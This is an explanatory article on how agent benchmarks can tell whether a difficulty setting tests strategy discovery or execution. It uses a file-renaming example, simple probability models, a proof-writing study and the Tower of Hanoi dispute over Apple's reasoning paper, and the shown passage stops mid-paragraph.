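# Strategy discovery and scalable execution in agent benchmarks: how to tell which one is being tested

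## What a difficulty setting can make harder

An agent benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program, navigating a maze or filling in a timetable. Many of these benchmarks let their designers make a task harder by raising a number, such as the number of files, the length of the path or the number of conditions in a hidden rule. Raising some of these numbers steadily lowers the score, but others stop affecting it once the system has found the right method, and it is then unclear what the benchmark was measuring.

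An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. Software around the model sends it a prompt, carries out the action it outputs, shows it the result, and repeats the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the minimum that turns a model into an agent. The harness is the software that provides the loop and the model's tools and memory, although researchers have not settled on a single definition.

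The harness can change the score a good deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. Testing "an agent" therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. It defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Because agents behave differently from run to run, testers give them several trials at each task.

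### Why designers build tasks with settings

The older way to make a benchmark is to collect tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects, and an agent passes a task if its fix passes the project's tests. Public tasks become less reliable as tests over time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every frontier model the company probed could reproduce, for some tasks, the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had hidden tests that enforced details the task description never mentioned.

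The alternative is a generator, a program that produces tasks from a random seed and a few parameters. Each new seed gives a new instance, and the generator can work out the answer as it builds the task, so there is no fixed answer key to memorise. A difficulty setting, often called a difficulty knob, is a parameter the designer can change to make the task harder, and its levels are the values it can take. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse and edit the internal numbers of neural networks, has difficulty settings that grow exponentially. In one task, the agent must trace "dead" neurons through 3 layers at the first level and 9 at the second, with a cap at 24. This growth is meant to keep good agents below the ceiling, where scores are so near the maximum that the test can't tell them apart.

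Fresh instances guard against memorised answers but not against a known method, since a method that works for one instance may work for all of them.

Designers also like difficulty settings because they can control how environments differ. Two hand-built environments may differ in many ways at once, but *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) composes mazes from a declared list of parameters, so anyone can state exactly how two mazes differ.

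How much control a designer gets depends on what each setting changes. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) has 37 small grid-world tasks with four levels each, and moving up a level can enlarge the grid, complicate the constraints, add objects and lengthen the episode. If the score drops between two levels, any of these changes could be the cause. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies two kinds of difficulty separately. The agent fills each empty cell in a grid, such as a week's course timetable, from 25 candidates. Some candidates break a rule for that cell. Others are decoys, which satisfy the cell's rule but break a limit on the whole grid, such as total price. The number of empty cells sets the length of the task, and the number of decoys sets how hard the choices are.

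With no decoys, the agents' step counts rose roughly in line with the number of cells. This shows only that the task got longer, which need not make it harder for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. But scores fell as the number of decoys increased in grids with 15 empty cells, and across the full set of combinations they fell as either number increased. The tools contributed to this, because Yang and colleagues deliberately withheld any query that would return all the candidates' attributes at once, so the agent had to work step by step. An agent with a command line and the underlying data files could perhaps have written one program to search the whole grid, and the number of cells might then have mattered much less.

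### Finding a method and carrying it out

A strategy is a method that would solve the task if the agent carried it out correctly. Strategy discovery means finding such a method, including any hidden rule it depends on. Execution means carrying out a known strategy correctly to the end.

Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection*, a brain-imaging study, adopts a definition of a strategy as a procedure or set of procedures for achieving a higher-level goal. It separates how people choose a strategy for each problem from how quickly and accurately they execute it.

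Agents can be much better at executing a strategy than at discovering one. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings from the history of public projects. A refactoring is a rewrite that improves a program's structure without changing its behaviour. Agents received either a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging about 1,900 characters, or only an area to improve, in about 38 characters. The score combined the project's own tests with checks for the code patterns that the human developers had removed or introduced. The best agent scored 69.6% with the detailed description, and no agent reached 8% when working directly from the short one. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that found a different but sensible refactoring would still miss the human developers' patterns.

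*Skeptic* (2026) reports a robotics case in which human taste plays no part. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 0 of 50 held-out attempts on seven manipulation tasks when it had to find its own strategy, but it could execute those tasks once the experimenters supplied one. Giving an agent the rules, plan or method is called strategy disclosure. The failures that remain after disclosure are mostly in execution.

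Scalable execution is execution that stays reliable as the task gets larger. An agent can achieve it by carrying out each step very accurately, or by writing a program that takes no more effort to write for a large task than for a small one.

### Correcting n files

Suppose an agent has access to a large project folder. Most of the files follow an undocumented naming rule. The other n files break it, and the agent must correct their names. A grader then compares every file's name with the correct one.

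The designer can set n, which might be 10, 100 or 1,000, and the complexity of the rule. A simple rule might require names to use lower-case letters and hyphens. A complex rule might also require each test file to take the name of the module it tests, and the name of each file in the archive folder to start with a year taken from the file's first line, not from its date on the disk.

Real software often has unstated rules like these, with exceptions. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library in which several filters return a special "undefined" value when they receive no input, but not every filter that handles a sequence does so. The paper's tool infers such conventions by forming a hypothesis from the source code, checking it against the rest of the code and looking for counterexamples. An agent in the file task has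 to do much the same with names.

An agent that edits by hand opens a file, works out the new name, renames the file and goes on to the next. At n = 1,000 it does this a thousand times, so even a small chance of a mistake on each file makes at least one mistake very likely. The record of its earlier steps also grows, and the harness may eventually have to compress it.

An agent that has worked out the rule and has a command line can write a script, a short program that goes through the folder and renames whatever breaks the rule. The script for 1,000 files is the same as the script for 10. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) reports that agents often use scripts this way on several kinds of coding task. The number of files may still have a small effect, because a larger folder is more likely to contain an oddity that the script handles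 badly, such as two files that would end up with the same name. If the designer keeps the range of oddities fixed as the number of files grows, adding files has very little effect on difficulty.

A more complex rule makes the task harder for both agents. Each added condition gives them more names to compare and more ways to settle on a rule that is almost right. If the agent writing a script has misunderstood the archive folder, the script misnames every archived file, whether there are 5 or 500.

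*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 70 refactoring tasks in real code, with reference solutions that changed between 35 and 2,073 lines. Scores fell as the required changes got larger, then rose slightly for tasks above 571 lines, many of which were mass renames. The file example would lead one to expect a small recovery among such mechanical bulk edits, but with so few tasks in each size group the rise could be chance, and the tasks differed in much besides size.

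Whether n matters also depends on the harness. If the same model has no command line, only a tool that renames one file per call, it has to do a thousand separate operations. *Anchor* (2026) reports that on identical tasks in business-management software, GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task in a coding harness and $17.65 in a browser. The two harnesses differed in their tools and in how the agent interacted with the software, so scripting may not explain the whole gap.

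### What did the benchmark test?

If agents succeed in 60% of trials at both n = 10 and n = 1,000, then n is a flat setting, meaning that changing it does not measurably affect the score over the range the designer tried. If the designer presented the benchmark as a test of long work, this result raises the question of whether it was one.

If the score stays flat as n, the number of files, rises from 10 to 1,000, the failures may all be trials in which the agent never found the rule. In that case the score measured rule-finding, and the other 990 files added nothing to the measurement. But the agents that succeeded still finished a thousand-file job without an error, the way a competent engineer would. That ability is useful even if changing n does not reveal differences in it. A flat line at the ceiling would be even less informative, as would one at the floor, where scores are so close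 to zero that a harder setting cannot lower them.

The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the target was a composite of several abilities, and the paper recommends measuring each of these separately. The file task is also a composite, because its single score combines rule-finding and renaming.

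In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman give a simple example of how a claim can fail to match the measurement behind it. The claim is about mathematical reasoning, but it rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. A claim about long work that rests on n alone could have the same flaw.

### Where the line is unclear

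A script is hard to classify as strategy or execution. Deciding to write one is a choice of method, but writing it is also work that an agent can get wrong. Suppose an agent knows the rule exactly but writes a search pattern that skips any name with two dots in it. If the strategy was "apply this rule with a script", the bug is an error of execution. But if the agent had been given the finished script, it would only have had to run a single command, which suggests that the code was part of the strategy.

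One workable way to separate strategy from execution is to check what grows with n, the number of files. The rule, the advice to write a script and even the code itself can count as strategy, because they would all fit in a note whose length does not depend on n. Execution is whatever the agent must do again for each additional file. This test counts debugging as strategy, which is a little odd, and it leaves almost no execution to measure when the agent has a script. A designer who runs a disclosure experiment should state exactly what the agent received, since "we gave it the strategy" could mean the rule, a plan or working code.

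A scripted policy is a fixed program that plays a task by a known method. Berseth supplied one for each of the 37 tasks in Agentick as a reference for scoring. If one short scripted policy corrects the files at every value of n, then raising n never requires a new method. That result would not show whether an agent would find the method by itself.

Discovery and execution also overlap in time. An agent may rename twenty files by hand, notice that the next one does not fit the rule it had in mind, revise the rule and only then write a script. Its early execution was then part of its discovery. Another agent may know how to write the script but still edit by hand because the job looks small. If that agent switches to a script at around fifty files, n will matter below fifty and hardly matter above it. A designer who tries 5, 20 and 40 files may then see a slope, while one who tests the same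 agent and rule with 100 and 1,000 files may see a flat line.

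## What theory predicts about each kind of difficulty

An agent succeeds at the file-renaming task only if it both finds the rule and applies it correctly to all n files, so the simplest mathematical model multiplies two probabilities:

success = D × E(n)

D is the chance that the agent discovers a working strategy. E(n) is the chance that an agent with such a strategy executes it correctly on a task of size n. In this model, a more complex rule lowers D, and extra files can lower E(n).

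### Renaming by hand and by script

Suppose the agent finds the rule in 40% of trials, so D = 0.4, and then renames files one at a time, getting each one right with probability p = 0.99. If mistakes on different files are independent, the chance of getting all n files right is E(n) = p^n. For 10 files that is about 0.90, so the agent succeeds in about 0.4 × 0.90 = 36% of trials. It succeeds in about 15% of trials with 100 files and 5% with 200.

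Suppose the agent instead writes a script that works 95% of the time. The agent then succeeds in 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 of trials, whether there are 10 files or 1,000.

| Files to correct | By hand, D = 0.4 | By hand, D = 0.2 | By script, D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Halving the chance that the agent finds the rule halves the score at every n, but the loss in percentage points shrinks as the task grows, from 18 points at 10 files to less than 3 at 200. A designer who varies the rule's complexity only on large tasks may see almost no effect, because execution errors have already pushed the score close to zero. A complex rule could also lower p, since the agent has more to check on each file, and the hand-editing curve would then fall more steeply.

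An agent can execute a task of length n half the time when p^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that n grows quickly once p is high. At p = 0.99, n is about 69 files, and at p = 0.999 it is about 693. A test of single renamings would show less than one percentage point of difference between these two agents, though the second can handle jobs ten times as long.

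These lengths describe execution alone. An agent with D = 0.4 lacks the right rule in 60% of its unaided trials, so it cannot succeed in half of them at any length, however accurate its execution becomes.

### When the assumptions fail

The hand-editing figures are based on the assumptions that errors are independent and equally likely on every file, that the agent never corrects an error, and that n has no effect on D. None of these assumptions holds for real agents.

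Errors often cluster in some trials. If an agent makes no mistakes in half of its trials and gets each file right 98% of the time in the other half, its average accuracy is still 99%. But it gets through 100 files without error 57% of the time, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. At 200 files, the figures are 51% and 13%. With clustered errors, the success rate levels off because most of the error-prone trials have already failed and the error-free ones don't fail at any length.

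Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *APIFlow-Bench*. Their benchmark has agents complete chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services, and it also tests each subtask on its own. If an agent's errors were independent, its score on a chain would be the product of its success rates on the separate subtasks. This prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two subtasks. For chains of 20, the predicted score was 41.4%, but the 19 language models tested averaged 74.4%.

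Some of that gap comes from the grading. A chain's grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so an agent can skip the others. The typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain made 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues think the rest of the gap reflects correlated ability, meaning that a model that completes the early subtasks in one simulated service tends to complete the later ones too. Their data do not show how much each factor contributes.

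The same issue has complicated research on how agents' success falls with task length in general. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, with length defined as the time a human would need. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the data fairly well. This is p^n again, with minutes in place of files, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

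When discovery can fail, doubling the task length no longer squares the success rate. In the file example, success at 100 files is 0.146, which squares to 0.02, but the formula gives 0.05 at 200 files because doubling the task squares E(n) without changing D. Many trials fail from the start because the agent doesn't discover the strategy, and the others fail at a steady rate. Someone who looked only at the overall scores would wrongly conclude that the agent became more reliable as the task went on.

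Ord dropped the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The fit implied that every language model's failure rate declined during the task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot establish such a decline. A set of tasks that each have a constant failure rate produces the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

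Zhao also tested whether p stays the same when n changes. The language model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic steps, and each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain with the same numbers. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when the task went on to step 48. The same effect appeared in three more experiments, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b.

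In the file task, accuracy on 10 files may therefore overestimate accuracy on 1,000, because the agent would be reading a much longer list of names. Accuracy can also fall during a single run, as Sinha and colleagues found when a model's earlier mistakes stayed in its context.

An agent that corrects some of its own mistakes can complete longer tasks. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software, and found that the agents later fixed 725 of them without help. If the file-renaming agent caught half its mistakes, its effective accuracy per file would rise from 0.99 to 0.995. Its success rate at 100 files would rise from 0.15 to 0.24, and the task length it could execute correctly half the time would double to about 138 files.

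However, an agent does not always use the evidence it has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover overall. Checking also does little for an agent that has the wrong rule, since it will check the names against that rule.

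The number of files can affect discovery too. A folder with 1,000 misnamed files may offer more clues to the rule than a folder with 10, or it may make the few revealing cases harder to find. For a hand-editing agent with p = 0.999, going from 10 files to 100 lowers E(n) from 0.99 to 0.90. If the extra examples also raise D from 0.40 to 0.44, the score stays at about 0.40 even though both discovery and execution have changed.

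Finally, an agent may use different methods in different trials. Suppose that when it finds the rule, it writes a script half the time and edits by hand the other half, with the accuracies from the table. Its score falls from 0.37 at 10 files to 0.26 at 100 and 0.22 at 200, then levels off at about 0.19, where nearly all its successes come from scripts.

### Separating discovery from execution

An unaided score of 0.36 could come from an agent that finds the rule 40% of the time and applies it correctly 90% of the time, or from one with those rates reversed. The first agent needs to get better at working out rules and the second at applying them, but the score doesn't show which. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) argues that final success likewise cannot distinguish a badly chosen plan from a badly executed one. In its experiments on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household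 tasks, replacing a general-purpose executor with executors built for each type of plan raised success from 0.48 to 0.92. A designer who had only the 0.48 could not have known how much execution was limiting the agent.

Testing several values of n helps only if the designer already knows the shape of E(n). If E(n) is p^n, two scores are enough. In the file example, dividing the score at 100 files by the score at 10 gives p^90, which yields p = 0.99 and then D = 0.4. If the agent's errors cluster, as in the example where half the trials are perfect, the same calculation on its scores at 100 and 200 files gives D of about 0.25 instead of the true 0.4. If the agent uses a script, the score stays the same as n grows, so testing more values doesn't help. A constant score of 0.38 could come from D = 0.4 with a script that works 95% of the time or from D = 0.95 with one that works 40% of the time.

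Strategy disclosure avoids this problem by changing D directly. If the designer tells the agent the rule, D should be close to 1, so the score estimates E(n). Dividing the unaided score by the score with disclosure gives an estimate of D. At 100 files, this is 0.146 / 0.366 = 0.4 for the hand-editing agent and 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.4 for the agent with a script. The calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, and the designer can repeat it at every n to see whether D changes.

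This comparison assumes that the agent understands and uses what it is told, and that it executes a supplied strategy about as well as one it found itself. It also needs E(n) to be well above zero. If the agent fails at 1,000 files even when given the rule, both scores are near zero and their ratio doesn't measure discovery. Execution can be weak even on ordinary tasks. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a 36.4% success rate for web agents working from human-written plans.

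### The Discovery–Execution framework

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) applies the same division to mathematical proofs. Discovery means finding the key ideas, and execution means turning them into a complete, valid proof. The paper examines how much a language model gains from more computation on a fixed problem, and counts that computation in blocks of 200,000 output tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces.

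A model that finds a strategy early has more blocks left to finish the proof than one that finds it late. Let d(k) be the chance that it first finds a workable strategy in block k, and e(j) the chance that it completes the proof within j blocks of finding one, counting the block in which it found it. The chance of a finished proof after K blocks is then

s(K) = d(1) × e(K) + d(2) × e(K − 1) + … + d(K) × e(1)

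This sum is a convolution. Each term is the probability of discovery at one possible moment, multiplied by the probability of finishing in the time that remains.

For example, suppose a model that has not yet found a strategy has a 20% chance of finding one in each block. Once it has a strategy, it finishes within one block half the time and within two blocks 80% of the time. After one block, s(1) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. After two blocks, the model may have found the strategy in the first block, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or in the second, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The total is 0.24. Treating the second block as a fresh attempt with the same 10% success rate would give 0.19. The difference comes from runs in which the model found a strategy in the first block but needed more time to carry it out.

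Hasan and colleagues make three assumptions in order to use this formula:

- The chance of completing a proof does not depend on when the model found the strategy.
- A model that receives a strategy from the experimenters executes it about as well as one it found itself.
- Discovery has no memory, so a model that has not yet found a strategy has the same chance of finding one in every block.

They then prove two propositions about how to divide a fixed budget, such as eight blocks, between one long attempt and several short ones.

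The first covers a model that always finishes a proof in the same block in which it finds the strategy. Only discovery matters for such a model, and the chance of discovery doesn't depend on earlier blocks, so another block of a long attempt is as likely to succeed as the first block of a new one. If q is the chance of success in one block, the chance of success with eight blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^8, however the experimenter divides them into attempts. Hasan and colleagues call this simple geometric scaling.

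In the second case, a model becomes more likely to finish when it has more blocks. If discovery is very rare, a single attempt that uses the whole budget is best. Eight blocks provide about eight chances of discovery however they are divided, and finding a strategy twice is too unlikely to matter. But a model that finds its strategy in a one-block attempt has only the rest of that block to finish, while one that finds it in the third block of an eight-block attempt has six blocks, counting the third.

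The result reverses if the model sometimes fails at execution and extra time never helps with it. Many short attempts are then best, because a model that has found a strategy but failed to execute it gains nothing by continuing. For example, an agent that writes a faulty script and never debugs it would get another chance by starting again.

### Testing the framework on olympiad problems

Hasan and colleagues tested these predictions on 57 olympiad-level problems, 35 of them from competitions held in 2026, with four language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Muse Spark 1.2. Each model made 24 separate one-block attempts at each problem without help. In other runs, it received a sketch, at most 25 words long, of a correct proof and had up to eight blocks to complete the proof. Each model did three of these sketch-assisted runs per problem, or 171 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the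 proofs. A panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists checked 50 of them and, for 48 of those, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on whether the problem was solved.

Once it had a sketch, GPT-5.5 had little to gain from extra time. It completed 162 of its 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight. Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so it often needed longer to carry out an idea it already had.

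Without help, GPT-5.5 solved 80.6% of its one-block attempts and Opus solved 51.6%. Dividing each figure by the model's one-block success rate with a sketch gives a rough estimate of its chance of discovering a strategy, which is 0.85 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Opus. These estimates suggest that most of the gap between the models comes from execution. The calculation pools easy and hard problems, which can distort the result, so Hasan and colleagues estimate discovery separately for each problem.

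They then used the measurements to predict how many of 171 longer unaided trials each model would solve, without using the results of those trials. The table compares the typical error of simple geometric scaling with that of the framework. The framework's figures come from a version that pools information across problems to steady its estimates.

| Language model | One 8-block attempt: geometric | One 8-block attempt: framework | Two 4-block attempts: geometric | Two 4-block attempts: framework |
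|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.40 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.16 | 2.87 | 9.16 | 2.96 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.26 | 6.25 | 5.61 | 5.58 |

*Prediction error in solved trials, out of 171 (root mean square). Lower is better.*

For Opus, measuring execution made the predictions much better. When Hasan and colleagues removed the gains from extra execution time in the basic version of the framework, its error for one long attempt rose from 3.68 to 19.47. For GPT-5.5, whose execution was nearly perfect after one block, simple geometric scaling was already accurate, and the framework did slightly worse on the single long attempt. This is roughly what the theory predicts. But the improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain for only one of the four models, Opus, so the evidence that execution needs to be measured separately comes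 largely from that model.

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the sketches mattered. On the 35 newer problems, Opus succeeded in 45 of 105 one-block attempts with no sketch, 73 with the right sketch and 41 with a sketch for a different problem. The other three models showed the same pattern, so the gain did not come simply from more text in the prompt.

A model given a 25-word sketch may still have to discover several smaller ideas to fill the gaps, and the framework counts that work as execution. Some of Opus's improvement over eight blocks could be discovery of this sort. A model may also depart from the sketch. In one proof that Hasan and colleagues reproduce in full, GPT-5.5 used a different method from the reference solution for a key step and still got full marks.

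### Where the predictions failed

The framework's predictions were least accurate for Muse. When Muse made four attempts of two blocks each, it solved 93 of 171 trials, while the framework had predicted 78.5. The main cause seems to be that Muse's success rate in the first block depended on its budget. It solved 27.0% of its attempts when it had only one block, but 34.8% within the first block of these two-block attempts. Substituting the higher rate after the fact raised the prediction to 94.4. The prompt stated the total budget, which may have changed how Muse worked, but Hasan and colleagues did not test this separately.

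The assumption that the timing of discovery makes no difference to execution also failed for Muse. Of 71 trials it had not solved after three blocks, Muse solved 34 within one block when given a sketch at the start of a new attempt, but only 17 when the same sketch was added to the unfinished attempt. Opus solved 20 of 48 such trials either way, and the timing made almost no difference for the two GPT models. Muse's earlier work may have made it harder for it to take up a new idea. This is a reason for agent benchmarks to supply the strategy at the start, or at least to report when the agent received it.

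There are larger obstacles to applying the results to agents. The models in this study could run code, but they were writing proofs and did not have to act on an environment that changed in response, as an agent does when it renames files. Compute also differs from task size. Another block gives a model more time on the same problem, so its chance of having solved it can only stay the same or rise. An agent given another hundred files has more work and, if its budget is fixed, less time for each file. An agent that edits by hand may run out of budget before it finishes, while one with a script probably won't. To learn how execution depends on n, a designer would have to supply the strategy at several task sizes and keep the budget either fixed or in proportion to the work.

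## Puzzles scaled up without tools: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple published an experiment that varied the size of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with and without the solution method in the prompt. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

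One short method works for any number of disks. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The solver moves each smaller stack the same way, down to a single disk. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255, and 15 disks take 32,767.

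Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves to write out, but a program that prints them needs only a few lines for any number of disks. Adding disks is therefore like adding files in the renaming example.

### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without this working, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools and had to give a complete list of moves in one answer. A simulator checked each move, and a single wrong move failed the attempt. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

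The study included three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order.

On small puzzles, models without extra written reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The extra reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with extra reasoning solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its 8-disk attempts and collapsed at 9. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning,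 although they had most of their token allowance left.

The first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it went wrong as early as move 4.

Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive method to the prompt as pseudocode. Scores did not improve, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This suggests that D, the chance of discovering the method, was already close to 1, and that the models failed to carry it out. Only the results at around 7 and 8 disks support this inference, because on larger puzzles scores are near zero with or without the pseudocode.

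Checker Jumping gave the same result, but it is weaker evidence. The pseudocode for that puzzle is a general search procedure, which tries each legal move and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify which checker to move, so the model still had to search for the solution.

### The objections

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen objects, among other things, that the number of moves in a solution doesn't show how hard each move is to choose. The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions, but a player who knows the method can work out each move easily. Blocks World has much shorter solutions, but finding them can take a lot of search. This could explain why a model can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail at a much shorter puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues instead suggest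 that models fail at River Crossing because the web has few examples of it with more than a couple of pairs. Both explanations could be true.

Lawsen also objected that long answers can run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Models may also stop before they reach the limit. In one replication, a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long".

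Lawsen then asked four models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The comment reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a firm statistical result. Only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also been in Apple's study.

The remaining major objection concerns River Crossing. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's team scored models as failing on puzzles of that size.

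### Can the comment be trusted?

The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had written the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that it was meant as "obvious satire", but that after hearing from a researcher that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that quality, Lawsen "realised I'd messed up".

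At least one of the errors mattered, because an early version of the comment assumed that a model would rewrite all its previous moves at every step. That put the output limit at around 7 disks, very near the observed collapse. The current version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that the models failed well below it. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as an "error-ridden joke" and defended Apple's findings as the latest of many demonstrations that neural networks struggle outside their training data.

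But several of the objections have support elsewhere. Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of their paper. They also accept that programs for these puzzles are well established and are probably in the models' training data, and give this as a reason for not allowing tools. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also assume that language models can easily write code for such tasks.

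*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that flaws in the experiment undermine Apple's conclusion, and describes the collapse as an "agentic gap". The Decoder quotes the researcher Lawrence Chan, who asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when even chatbots come with a code interpreter.

### Did the models run out of room?

Shojaee and colleagues replied to their critics in an appendix. They point out that the collapse begins at 7 or 8 disks, where the whole solution fits easily within the limit, and that the first wrong move comes long before the end of the list. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

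The table compares the output-limit explanation with a simpler one, in which a model has the same small chance of error on every move. An accuracy of 99.33% per move matches DeepSeek-R1's result at 8 disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Success at 99.33% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
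| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 |

*Token counts assume 10 tokens per move and leave out the model's working.*

The move list for 8 disks needs only 4% of the 64,000-token limit, so the limit can't explain the collapse. A model that stopped early would leave a short list of correct moves, but the simulator found wrong moves near the start. These results do not rule out that the models put in less effort because they expected a long answer.

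R1's fall from 18% at 8 disks to about zero at 9 is consistent with constant accuracy per move. Constant accuracy predicts a 3% success rate at 9 disks, and a model with that rate would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. The drop looks sudden partly because each added disk doubles the length of the task.

Constant accuracy per move fits Claude's results less well. A model that almost always gets through 31 moves should usually get through 50, but Claude failed before move 50 with 12 disks. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzle, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic.

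Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. With the temperature at zero, R1 collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, so removing the randomness did not help.

### Smaller steps and an external board

Two follow-ups in 2025 changed how the models gave their answers. In July, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages. At each stage it received the current position and had to give only the next few moves, so no single answer had to be long. In 10 trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about 8 disks up. It also used fewer tokens per request on the hardest puzzles, which counts against the idea that models cut back only because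 the full answer would be too long.

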